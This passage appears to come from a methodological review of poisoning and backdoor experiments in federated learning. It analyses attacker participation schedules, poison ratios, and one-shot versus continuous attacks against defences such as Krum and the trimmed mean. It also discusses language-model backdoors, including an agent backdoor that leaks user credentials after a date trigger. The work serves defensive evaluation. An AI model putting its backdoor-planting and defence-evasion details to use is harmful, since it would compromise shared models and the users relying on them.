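The fixed schedule's small advantage over random sampling probably comes partly from how the attackers in Sun and colleagues' experiments cooperate. A lone attacker scales up its update to cancel the averaging, so it can replace the shared model almost entirely with a backdoored one. When several attackers are in the same round, they divide that one update between them, so the extra attackers add little. At M = 3.3%, random sampling leaves about 37% of rounds without an attacker and puts two or more in about 26%, while the fixed schedule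 attacks every round with the same average number of malicious clients. At M = 0.33%, the difference almost disappears because random sampling attacks 9.4% of rounds and the schedule attacks 10%.

Sun and colleagues used fixed frequency for the rest of their experiments because it favours the attacker and makes it easier to see which rounds were attacked. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, add that fixed frequency makes results vary less between trials, so methods are easier to compare. Their attack on language models alters only the model's internal representation of a few rare trigger words. Honest clients' data seldom contains those words, so their training barely disturbs the backdoor.

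Yoo and Kwak's main experiment on news articles shows how much the draw can matter. It had 100 clients, one of them malicious (M = 1%), and sampled ten per round for only 50 rounds. With random sampling, the malicious client would take part five times on average, but at most twice in about 11% of runs and at least eight times in about 12%. An attack tested in a lucky run could easily beat a better one tested in an unlucky run. They ran five trials, which is too few to rely on such differences averaging out.

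The gap between the last attack and the end of training also varies under random sampling. This matters because Yoo and Kwak measure the final result in the last round, after honest updates may have begun to erase the backdoor. A fixed schedule gives all methods the same gap.

The total number of malicious updates is more stable in longer runs with more attackers. With ten malicious clients out of 100, BackFed's 300-round window should contain about 300 malicious updates, with a standard deviation of only 16. Fixed frequency therefore helps most when malicious updates are rare.

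It also makes very small malicious shares possible in a small simulation. Yoo and Kwak report a backdoor accuracy above 90% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with only 0.1% of clients malicious. They had 100 clients, so 0.1% is a tenth of a client. They simulated this as one malicious update every 100 rounds, or about two in the 200-round run. Each of those updates was one of only ten in its round. In a system that samples 50 clients per round, the same M would give about ten malicious updates in 200 rounds, each with a fifth of the weight.

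The main weakness of fixed frequency is that it never produces a round with several attackers, so it cannot test whether a robust rule still works when random sampling selects several at once. The formula for f also stops making sense once M × n exceeds 1, because a single attacker cannot appear more than once per round. For example, with 20 malicious clients out of 100 and ten sampled per round, f would be half a round.

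A better way to reduce the noise is to draw a random schedule once and reuse it for every attack and defence in the comparison. The malicious clients and their data should also stay the same within a schedule, so that every method is tested with the same number of malicious clients in each round. The experimenter repeats this with several schedules, because the ranking of methods might change from one to another, and reports the differences between methods within each schedule. This takes no more computing time than drawing a new schedule for every run.

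### What forced participation assumes

Suppose a study has 100 clients, four of them malicious, and samples ten per round. Random sampling would select an average of 0.4 malicious clients per round. If the simulation instead forces all four into every round, the paper can still truthfully report M as 4%, but the server receives as many malicious updates as it would on average with random sampling and M at 40%.

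Forcing every malicious client into every round multiplies their appearances by N/n. The factor is 10 in this example and would be 10,000 in a system that samples 1,000 phones out of ten million. In a cross-silo system, such as a group of banks or hospitals, every client takes part anyway, so the factor is 1 and forced participation is realistic.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise forced participation. They calculate that if the server samples ten of 100 clients, an attacker must compromise at least 71 to have a 99% probability of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. This figure comes from the binomial distribution, which treats the ten draws as independent and would allow the server to pick the same client twice. Under the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for sampling without repeats,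 69 malicious clients are enough. The probability is 99.09% with 69 and 98.88% with 68.

The argument depends on the 99% figure, but a difference of two clients doesn't affect it. An attacker with 40 clients would have four in an average round, and at least four in 63% of rounds. That is a fairer way to translate "four attackers in every round" into random sampling, unless the attack fails whenever a round has only three. It still requires 40% of the population, so Chen and colleagues are right that this kind of set-up greatly exaggerates what an attacker could do with a few clients.

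Their second calculation is more misleading. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, when the server samples a tenth of the clients in each round. But this is the chance that one particular client is drawn in all five rounds. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious and any of them can continue the attack, the chance of drawing at least one is 0.67 per round, and 0.67⁵, or about 13%, for all five. A group of devices that share a trigger would therefore get five rounds in a row far more often than an attack that needs the same device every time.

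### When the attackers are no longer sampled together

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger among the malicious clients, shows that whether an attack seems to work can depend on how the attackers participate. According to Dao and colleagues, the attackers in the original evaluation took part together at a fixed frequency. In BackFed, they join rounds at random, with M at 10%.

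Under plain averaging, DBA then reached an ASR of 37.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for an attack in which every malicious client trained on the whole trigger. On FEMNIST, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. Dao and colleagues gave both triggers the same number of pixels. Restoring the original grouping made the backdoor succeed more often and last longer.

Dao and colleagues explain that trigger fragments arriving in different rounds no longer reinforce one another. The CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with this explanation. When a trigger is split into four fragments, all four can arrive in the same round only if it has at least four malicious clients, and only 0.8% of rounds do.

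The FEMNIST results fit this explanation less well. BackFed samples 30 of 3,550 FEMNIST clients per round, so a round has three malicious clients on average, and about 35% of rounds have four or more. If DBA only needed all its fragments to arrive together, it should have done better on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10, but it did far worse. Perhaps DBA needs malicious clients to make up a large share of the round, since four clients are 40% of a CIFAR-10 round but 13% of a FEMNIST round. Or perhaps small fragments are harder to learn on FEMNIST.

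Other groups also found that DBA performs worse outside its original setting. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) compared DBA with the paper's own attack, F3BA, under both kinds of participation. With random selection, DBA failed on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, even though the server had no defence. F3BA succeeded on both datasets tested, in both settings.

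Yoo and Kwak adapted DBA to text by giving malicious clients different trigger words. With one malicious client every ten rounds, the backdoor did not last throughout training, and random sampling made the results worse. They suggest the backdoor faded during the ten-round gaps, whereas attackers in the original DBA study took part every round or two.

These findings all show that DBA depends heavily on participation, but they don't isolate the reason. Switching from forced to random participation usually both separates the attackers and reduces the number of malicious updates. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, the proportion of malicious clients among those sampled was much lower with random selection, which would have put any attack at a disadvantage.

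A cleaner test would keep the number of malicious updates constant and change only their grouping. For example, four attackers could all take part in one round out of every four, or one of them could take part in each round. If DBA works only in the first arrangement, it needs the attackers to arrive together. If it works equally well in both, the earlier successes came from the number of malicious updates. (Whether splitting the trigger helps at all is a separate matter, which requires a comparison with whole-trigger clients on the same schedule.)

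### Does the number of clients per round matter?

The effect of increasing n depends on what the experimenter holds constant. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) tested a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 clients per round, and never more than one attacker in a round. With fewer than 20 clients, the attack worked after poisoning 100 random rounds out of the first 500, but with more than 20 it needed additional rounds. Because a single attacker is 20% of a round of five and only 3.3% of a round of 30, the experiment shows the effect of reducing the attacker's share of the round. It doesn't show that sampling more clients makes a system with a given M safer.

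Shejwalkar and colleagues kept M at 1% and varied n. They saw no noticeable effect on untargeted attacks, except that model poisoning under plain averaging became more damaging as n grew.

The arithmetic explains both results. Under equal-weight averaging, each update has a weight of 1/n, and a round has M × n malicious updates on average, so their combined weight averages M, whatever the value of n. As long as the size of each malicious update is limited, sampling more clients brings in more malicious updates but dilutes each one by the same factor.

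That cancellation fails if the attacker can make its update as large as it likes, because one such update ruins the model whatever its weight. Then all that matters is how soon the server picks a malicious client. With M at 0.01%, this takes about 200 rounds on average when n is 50, and about 20 when n is 500.

With a larger n, the share of malicious clients varies less from round to round, which helps robust rules but doesn't show in the average. The following figures assume that clients are drawn at random from a very large population.

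| Clients per round, n | Rounds with at least one attacker, M = 1% | Rounds at least half malicious, M = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.0002% |

The middle column matters for a server that uses plain averaging and accepts updates of any size, and it gets worse as n grows. If the server uses the median, the right-hand column matters more. Honest clients would lose their majority about once every 30 rounds with ten clients per round, and practically never with 50. The experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues could not have revealed this benefit of a larger n, because at M = 1% a round that is half malicious is extremely rare even when n is 10.

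Sampling more clients also requires more computation. Multi-Krum compares every update with every other, so going from 50 clients per round to 5,000 multiplies the server's work by about 10,000, while norm bounding needs only 100 times as much. Experiments with ten clients per round cannot show whether a defence is practical to run at production scale. They also expose it to far more rounds in which malicious clients are heavily overrepresented than it would face there at the same M. Experimenters who can't simulate thousands of clients per round should at least test two or three values of n with M held constant, and report how many malicious clients the server drew in each round.

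## How much of a malicious client's data should be poisoned?

In many data-poisoning experiments, a malicious client trains on a mixture of poisoned and clean samples, which papers describe with a "poison ratio" or "poisoning rate". Those terms can have at least four meanings, and confusing these meanings can make an attacker's effort look ten times larger or smaller than it is.

### Four quantities with one name

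Most often the term means p, the fraction of a malicious client's own samples that it poisons.

The poisoning rate p can also mean the fraction of each training batch that is poisoned. In BackFed's image experiments, malicious clients poison 20 of the 64 samples in every batch as they assemble it, so p is about 31% and every training step includes some poison. If an attacker instead chooses a fixed set of samples to poison in advance, some batches may contain none. For example, if a client has 500 samples, ten of them poisoned, and draws batches of 64, about a quarter of its batches contain no poison.

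Some papers give the number of poisoned samples instead of the percentage p. A p of 31% is about 156 samples for a client with 500, but only six for a client with 20.

Finally, the ratio can refer to all the training data in the system. If every client holds the same amount of data, this is M × p. If each malicious client holds s times as many samples as an honest one, it is:

M × s × p / (M × s + 1 − M)

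BackFed has M at 10% and p at 31%, so about 3.1% of all training data is poisoned. An attacker could reach the same total by controlling only 3.1% of the clients and poisoning everything they hold. Suppose there are 3,200 clients with 64 samples each, and the server samples ten per round:

| | 10% of clients, partly poisoned | 3.1% of clients, fully poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 320 | 100 |
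| Poisoned samples per malicious client | 20 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Poisoned samples in total | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Share of all training data | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Rounds with at least one malicious client | 65% | 27% |

A paper that reports only "3.1% poisoned data" could mean either attacker. Only one of them needs to control 320 devices.

### Stronger updates are easier to filter

The two attackers also look different to the server. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, describe the update from a client with some poisoned data roughly as

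Δ ≈ (1 − λ) × Δ(task) + λ × Δ(backdoor)

plus noise, where λ is the effective contribution of the poisoned data. As a simplification, let λ equal p, and return to the model with one parameter. Honest clients send +0.10 and a fully poisoned client sends −0.50. A client with 31% poisoned data then sends about −0.09.

Both attackers lower the mean update across all 3,200 clients from 0.10 to 0.081, because their effect on the mean depends on M × p. But the distance between a malicious update and an honest one depends only on p, and is 0.19 for the partly poisoned clients and 0.60 for the fully poisoned ones. If the server limits updates to a magnitude of 0.20, the partly poisoned updates stay the same, while the fully poisoned ones shrink from −0.50 to −0.20, which halves their effect. A defence tested only at p = 100% may therefore look better than it would against an attacker who controls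 more clients and poisons each one lightly.

Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the amount of label-flipped data held by a malicious client on FEMNIST, where an average client holds about 24 samples. With more poisoned data, the client's update grew larger and did more damage to the model's accuracy on clean data, which helps the attacker against plain averaging. But Multi-Krum selected most of the poisoned updates only when they came from about ten samples, and discarded most of them once the poisoned dataset was slightly larger than an honest client's.

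They therefore tuned the attack to each defence. Against Multi-Krum they tried poisoned datasets from half to three times the average size, running each size ten times, and reported the most damaging. Against the trimmed mean they used large datasets, because adding more poison kept moving the result further. An experiment that uses the same amount of poison against every defence may mostly show which defence works best against that amount.

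### Poisoned datasets up to 10,000 times the normal size

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested how the amount of poisoned data affects an attack. The server can't see how much data a client has, so the attacker can pool the data of all the clients it controls, flip the labels, and add noisy copies to make more. The team gave each malicious client 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times as much data as an average honest client, which held around 20 samples for FEMNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. At the maximum, each malicious CIFAR-10 client had 500,000 poisoned samples, ten times the size of the original training set. The team kept p at 100% throughout.

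The damage rose only slightly as the poisoned dataset grew. For FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with M up to 1%, Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the damage as negligible even when the poisoned dataset is 1,000 times the average size, including under plain averaging. They consider 100 times the average to be the practical limit, because a phone can process only a limited amount of data in a round and an organisation could notice an oversized contribution.

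The paper's main data-poisoning results used 20,000 samples per malicious client on FEMNIST, which is also about 1,000 times the average. In those results, FEMNIST lost 2 points at M = 0.1% according to one part of the paper and 5 points according to another. Either "negligible" includes losses of a few points or the two experiments disagree.

If M = 1% and each malicious client's dataset is 1,000 times the average size, the formula above puts the poisoned share of all training data at 91%. The model can withstand this if the server weights all clients equally, because malicious clients still send only 1% of the updates. If the server weights clients by dataset size, a single such client in a round of 50 would have 95% of the total weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a plain average and don't mention weighting by dataset size, so their result isn't evidence that a server using weighted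 FedAvg would be safe. Their recommendation to limit how much data each client can contribute would matter most on a server that uses these weights.

### Label flipping with partly poisoned clients

Many attackers can't poison all of a client's data. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li et al., 2024) studies detectors for spam texts and Android malware, and argues that attackers usually reach clients from outside. For example, they send spam that the phone's owner doesn't recognise, so it enters the training data as a normal message. They can't stop the phone from receiving other messages, or the owner from labelling those correctly. An attacker with enough control to poison all the data would do better to switch to model poisoning.

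Their main experiments had 200 clients, of which the server sampled 20 per round and combined the updates with FedAvg. Malicious clients flipped the labels of some of their samples. With M at 40% and p at 25%, the spam detector lost 0.81 points of accuracy and the malware detector 1.21. At p = 100%, the losses were 98.58 and 9.27 points. (Another table in the paper gives 8.01 for the same malware setting.)

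Bi and colleagues also varied M with p fixed at 100%, which makes it possible to compare different attackers with the same M × p:

| M × p | M and p | Spam, points lost | Malware, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% and 25% | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 10% and 100% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 40% and 50% | 4.02 | 1.26 |
| 20% | 20% and 100% | 9.68 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 40% and 75% | 45.79 | 1.54 |
| 30% | 30% and 100% | 41.83 | 3.25 |

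The pairs are fairly close given how noisy the results are (the 9.68 has a standard deviation of 14.5 points). For spam, both kinds of attacker do little damage at 10% and a lot at 30%. M × p therefore seems to be a reasonable first guide to the damage from label flipping under plain averaging, though it is only approximate here because the clients held different amounts of data.

The loss of 98.58 points is hard to believe. The detector's accuracy without an attack was 98.58%, so the attack would have reduced it to zero. The model would have to get every message wrong, even though 60% of the clients trained on correct labels. A detector that called every message spam would still be right about the spam. In the version with 20 organisations, the same attack lowered accuracy by 50 points, about what one would expect from a model that was guessing. The sharp rise between p = 50% and p = 75%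 is better evidence that the choice of p can reverse a conclusion.

### When every client is honest

Bi and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the data at each of 20 organisations and found a negligible effect. Zhao and colleagues poisoned the same share of data at each of ten clients, and their backdoor worked more than 90% of the time.

In their experiment, the attacker controls no clients. It plants poisoned samples in public or crowdsourced data, and honest clients unknowingly collect them. The study covers federated instruction tuning, in which organisations jointly train a language model to respond to requests. Ten clients with similar data trained two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, on trivia questions for 100 rounds. They used LoRA, a common method that updates only a small set of added parameters. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a meaningless string such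 as "tq".

With 10% of every client's data poisoned, the ASR ranged from 92.8% to 99.5% across the two models, two datasets and two kinds of trigger. The researchers then varied how much poison there was and how many clients had it:

| Clients with poisoned data | p in each of them | Share of all data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Over 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% or more | 6% or more | About 95% |
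| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Over 60% |

M × p, where M is now the share of clients that hold any poison, is a poor guide here. Poisoning 2% of the data in every client worked at least as well as poisoning 4% of all the data, but only in four of the ten clients. One likely reason is that a client's update stops getting much worse once its local model has learned the trigger, so some of the extra poison in those four clients is wasted. The six clean clients also pull the average back towards a model without the backdoor, which doesn't happen when all ten clients have some poison.

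The difference from Bi and colleagues' results probably comes from the type of attack. When an attacker flips labels, the poisoned samples conflict directly with correctly labelled samples of the same kind, which outnumber them nine to one at p = 10%. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so little of it conflicts with the poisoned samples in a backdoor attack.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) reports a similar difference within one system, an image classifier that ten clients trained to recognise sketches. Flipping the labels of one class worked only when the attacker relabelled most of that class's data. A backdoor reached an ASR of 21.9% with three malicious clients and 31.3% with five. The paper concludes that the amount of poisoned data reaching the aggregate explains an attack's strength better than the share of malicious clients does. For instance, if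 one client in ten were malicious but held very few samples of the class it was supposed to relabel, M would be 10% but hardly any data would be poisoned.

Spreading poison over honest clients also undermines defences that look for malicious clients. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Krum and FreqFed (which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates) kept the ASR close to zero when fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, but failed when more than half did. This makes sense for Krum, because it has no clean update to select if every client has some poison.

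A related problem is that the paper's measure of the threat is undefined when all clients are affected, which is the case the paper warns about most. The measure estimates the strength of the backdoor in the combined update by comparing the average update from affected clients with the average from clean ones, but then there are no clean ones.

An alternative is to inspect the data on each client, but this is harder when the data is split. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran GraCeFul, a filter designed for central training, separately on the data of each of ten clients. The filter found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned samples, and the ASR afterwards was still 22% to 92%. With fewer samples per client, it had trouble distinguishing poisoned data from clean data. The paper's own method, which also compares groups of samples across clients, found 92% to 100% of the poisoned samples.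 An experiment on such filters should therefore vary the number of samples per client as well as p.

By the usual definition, M is zero in all of these experiments, since the attacker controls no clients. A study of this threat should instead report how many clients hold poisoned samples and how many samples each one holds. Malicious clients are still the right unit to count when an attacker has to take over devices. So far, the evidence for the spread-out threat comes from experiments with ten clients that have similar data and take part in every round, a setup much closer to a group of companies than to a system of phones.

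### Counts or ratios?

Adding more clean data might not weaken a backdoor if little of that data contradicts it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in centralized training in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest.

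They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. The number of poisoned samples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

The number of poisoned samples needed depends on what the backdoor has to do. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Over 161 runs, they varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. No backdoor worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned samples, even when these were 49% of the data. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a reliable backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from only 23 samples.

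Near the threshold, ASR depends heavily on the random seed. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mixture with different seeds and got ASRs from 23% to 99.7%. The ratio of poisoned to clean samples also affected how easy the backdoors would be to notice. Where poisoned samples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 working backdoors also fired on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise.

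None of this shows that 250 samples would be enough in a federated system. In central training, a poisoned batch updates the model directly, and adding clean data to other batches doesn't shrink that update. In federated averaging, the server averages the malicious client's update with those of the other clients. Doubling the number of clients in a round by adding honest ones halves the weight of the malicious update, even though the number of poisoned samples stays the same.

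Clients also train in parallel. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned samples overall when each batch contained more of them. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. If so, poisoned samples that ten clients train on in the same round may have less effect than the same samples would in central training, where the steps follow one another.

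Federated systems also reuse samples at very different rates. In the fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues, the model trained on each sample once. In the ten-client experiment by Zhao and colleagues, every client made one pass over its data in each of 100 rounds, so training used each poisoned sample 100 times. In the FEMNIST system of Shejwalkar and colleagues, the server picked each client 0.7 times on average over the whole run, and a client made five passes over its data each time it was picked, so training used each sample fewer than four times on average. The same 250 samples would be used 25,000 times in the ten-client experiment and about 900 times in the FEMNIST system, and they would also have different weights in the average.

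A direct test would keep the poisoned samples and the clients that hold them fixed, and double the clean data in two separate ways. The first would give every client twice as many clean samples while keeping the number of training steps constant. The second would leave the clients' datasets unchanged and double the number of clients by adding honest ones. If the backdoor survives the first change but not the second, the number of poisoned samples matters within a client, but the malicious client's weight still limits the attack.

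Until someone runs that test, papers should report both counts and ratios. Readers can work out most of the other quantities from the number of poisoned samples per client, each client's dataset size, the number of local passes and how often the server selects those clients.

### Do malicious clients share a dataset?

Even a count of poisoned samples can be ambiguous, because several clients may hold the same ones. Suppose ten malicious clients have 500 samples each and poison about 31% of them. The system contains about 1,560 different poisoned samples if each client has its own data, but only 156 if all ten train on copies of one poisoned dataset. M, p and M × p are the same in both cases.

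Dao and colleagues compared the two arrangements for Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors last. The strength and durability of these attacks depended on whether the malicious clients shared their data. Neurotoxin restricts the malicious update to parameters that honest training rarely changes. Chameleon adjusts the features the model uses to recognise poisoned images, so that later honest training is less likely to undo the backdoor.

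Dao and colleagues explain that malicious clients with different data attack different parameters. Together they change more of the model, including parts that honest clients also train, so honest updates erase the backdoor more easily. The original evaluations of both attacks used a shared dataset, while BackFed gives each malicious client its own by default. A weaker result in BackFed could therefore come from this difference alone.

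Whether it is more realistic for malicious clients to share one dataset or use their own data depends on the attacker. Fake clients have no data of their own, so an attacker who wants them to train would probably send them all the same set. Malware that acts independently on each phone would have to use the data it finds there. Sharing may also weaken the attack, because it should make malicious updates more similar, and FoolsGold penalises similar updates. If the threat model allows both arrangements, the experiment should test both against each defence.

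### Choosing p for an experiment

An attacker who controls a device can choose p, so the experimenter should try several values against each defence, with the same number of trials for every defence, and report the strongest attack. If the attacker can only send poisoned samples to clients from outside, p should stay low. Values such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 25% would cover both the range where backdoors appeared in language models and the value that Bi and colleagues consider practical for label flipping.

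At least one comparison with M × p fixed is also worth running, such as 10% of clients with 31% of their data poisoned against 3.1% of clients with all of it poisoned. If a defence stops only the fully poisoned clients, it is probably detecting how unusual their updates are, and an attacker with enough devices could get past it by poisoning less of the data on each.

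## Does one poisoned round tell us the same as many?

On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues found that the trimmed mean almost completely stopped a backdoor when malicious updates arrived in a single round, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.8%. When malicious clients could poison any round in a 300-round window, the ASR under the same rule was 82.6%. Krum showed the opposite pattern, with an ASR of 75.8% after a single poisoned round and 5.1% under the longer attack. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could easily recommend a defence that fails the other.

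The tests differ in more than the number of poisoned rounds, though, and that makes the reversal harder to interpret than it looks.

### One-shot and continuous poisoning

One-shot poisoning happens in a single round, while continuous poisoning spreads malicious updates over many rounds. These can be every round, every tenth round, or whichever rounds the server samples a malicious client. Many papers call the two types single-shot and multi-shot, but "multi-shot" is ambiguous. When Dao and colleagues describe earlier work, they use it to mean that all the attackers take part continuously during the attack window. In their own experiments, it means that attackers take part only when they are randomly sampled, which leaves about a third of CIFAR-10 rounds with no attacker.

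Both terms describe how many rounds include poisoned updates, not how often the attacker changes the data. Someone who relabels a hospital's records once, before training starts, is poisoning continuously, because the hospital trains on those records in every round and sends a poisoned update each time. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues with planted samples, ten clients trained for 100 rounds, so poisoning the data once produced 1,000 poisoned updates.

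### Why one-shot attackers enlarge their updates

Because averaging divides each update by n, an attacker with a single chance usually enlarges its update. Suppose the shared model is w, and the attacker has trained a backdoored version, w*, that it wants the server to adopt. By the same reasoning as in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, it has to send:

Δ(malicious) = (n/η) × (w* − w) − (sum of the honest updates)

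Once training has nearly converged, the honest updates are small and largely cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them and multiply w* − w by n/η, where n is the number of clients per round and η is the server's learning rate. This is called model replacement, and Dao and colleagues used it for their one-shot attacks. With ten clients per round, the factor is 10 if η is 1 and 100 if η is 0.1.

Suppose the single parameter from the earlier examples has settled at 1.00 and the backdoor needs it at 0.50. With η at 1, a one-shot attacker sends −5.00, and the parameter drops to 0.50 in one round. An attacker who sends the unscaled difference between 0.50 and the current value in every round moves the parameter to 0.95, then to 0.905, and covers 90% of the distance in 22 rounds.

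That assumes the honest clients don't counteract the shift. If each honest client's update would undo 5% of it, the continuous attack stalls at about 0.66, however long it lasts. The one-shot attack still reaches 0.50, but after 30 honest rounds the parameter is back at 0.89. So even with no defence, which attack looks stronger can depend on when the experimenter measures the parameter.

Enlarging an update also makes it easier to notice. If the server limits updates to a magnitude of 0.20, it shrinks both −0.50 and −5.00 to −0.20, and the parameter moves only to 0.98. The one-shot attacker then gains nothing by enlarging the update, but the continuous attacker can try again in the next round.

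Most comparisons change the schedule and the size of the update together. An attacker can also enlarge updates in every round. Dao and colleagues did this in their language tasks, using model replacement over a 200-round window. The attack success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. Accuracy on one of the two tasks fell by more than 3% when the attack began, then gradually recovered. But malicious clients in those tasks poisoned all of their samples, so the results can't substitute for the combinations missing from the image experiments, which tested one round only with enlarged updates and many rounds only with ordinary ones.

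### Eight aggregation rules under both attacks

These are the ASRs that Dao and colleagues report for the fixed pixel trigger:

| Rule | CIFAR-10, one-shot | CIFAR-10, continuous | FEMNIST, one-shot | FEMNIST, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.4% | 58.2% | 87.6% | 65.2% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| RFA | 23.3% | 81.0% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 0.5% | 85.6% |
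| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 86.5% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Norm bounding | 0.0% | 48.9% | 0.5% | 66.9% |

(The one-shot handwriting results carry the label EMNIST in the paper, presumably for the same dataset.)

The trimmed mean and norm bounding both work well against the one-shot attack but poorly against the continuous one. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates. The one-shot attack's enlarged update stands out, so the trimmed mean discards its extreme values and norm bounding shrinks it. Updates in the continuous attack are ordinary in size and look much like honest ones. Norm bounding therefore has little to shrink, and it lowers the ASR on CIFAR-10 by only about 9 points compared with plain averaging.

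That explanation is convincing for norm bounding, where the arithmetic is simple. Under the trimmed mean, however, the backdoor may have got in and then faded before it was measured. The ASR in these experiments is normally averaged over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack window, but it is unclear which rounds the average covers when only one round is poisoned. If the poisoned round came at the start of the same window, about 270 honest rounds passed before the ASR was measured, and a backdoor that had faded by then would give the same score as one that never got in. The continuous attack's backdoor lasted only 20 rounds under the trimmed mean after the attack ended, by the paper's count of rounds with an ASR above 50%, so fading could partly explain the 0.8%.

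The continuous columns also show plain averaging, which has no defence, with an oddly lower ASR than the trimmed mean, RFA or FoolsGold. This might come from the server's learning rate, which Dao and colleagues set to 0.1 for the methods that have one. They found that a low rate slows a continuous attack but makes the backdoor last longer, and under plain averaging on CIFAR-10 it lasted 263 rounds. If the trimmed mean used a full step, part of the difference in ASR between it and plain averaging is due to their different learning rates.

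On CIFAR-10, the robust learning rate's ASR swung widely and reached 100% at some point in the continuous run, even though its average was low and the defense looks safe in all four columns.

### How many attackers were in Krum's bad round?

According to Dao and colleagues, Krum is reliable against continuous attacks but fails against one-shot attacks. The one-shot failure occurs only on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, one-shot attacks against Krum had a success rate of 0.6%.

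Their explanation for the failure is that enlarged updates lie far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum picks one of them. This requires roughly half the clients in the round to be malicious, unless the server sets f higher than Krum's guarantee allows. With ten clients, the highest allowed value is 3, and Krum then scores each update by its distance to its five nearest neighbours. If four clients are malicious, an honest update has five honest neighbours, all fairly close. A malicious update has only three malicious neighbours, so its score also includes two distant honest ones, and Krum picks an honest update. If six are malicious, each malicious update has five close neighbours, and Krum picks one of those updates.

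The published set-up doesn't make clear how many attackers there were. Dao and colleagues write that all malicious clients take part in the one-shot round. That would mean ten clients on CIFAR-10, enough to fill the round, and 355 on FEMNIST, where the round has only 30 places.

Using the same, smaller number of attackers on both datasets would explain why Krum failed on only one of them, since six attackers are a majority of ten clients but a fifth of 30. But with six attackers out of ten, the trimmed mean should also have had trouble on CIFAR-10, because it cannot discard all of their values. Its ASR of 0.8% suggests either that there were few attackers or that honest training had erased the backdoor before the ASR was measured. No single number of attackers obviously explains all the results in the column.

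The number of attackers matters because a round with six or more is very rare. If the server samples ten of 100 clients at random and ten of the 100 are malicious, such a round occurs about once in 31,000. If Krum's failure depended on such a round, we can infer little from it about an attacker who has to wait for the server to pick its clients. Until someone repeats the test with a stated number of attackers, the 75.8% is weak evidence against Krum.

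Krum works against some continuous poisoning attacks but not others. When the attackers used rare, unusual inputs as triggers, the ASR on FEMNIST was 96.5% despite Krum. With IBA, an attack that trains a separate model to generate its triggers, the ASR was 100% on both datasets.

### Changing the schedule but not the size

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the poisoning schedule. Four clients, standing for four agencies, trained a model to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. All four took part in every round, and one was malicious. The malicious client taught the model to label such incidents as normal when the footage was dark. It poisoned either sparsely or continuously, and in both cases multiplied its update by 1.5. The figures below average five versions of the attack, which differ in how many of the model's parameters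 the attacker changes.

| | Sparse | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on ordinary videos, FedAvg | 1.66 points | 7.51 points |
| Highest ASR, FedAvg | 56.7% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy lost, FedProx | 1.03 points | 4.23 points |
| Highest ASR, FedProx | 54.2% | 72.6% |

(FedProx is a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the shared model.)

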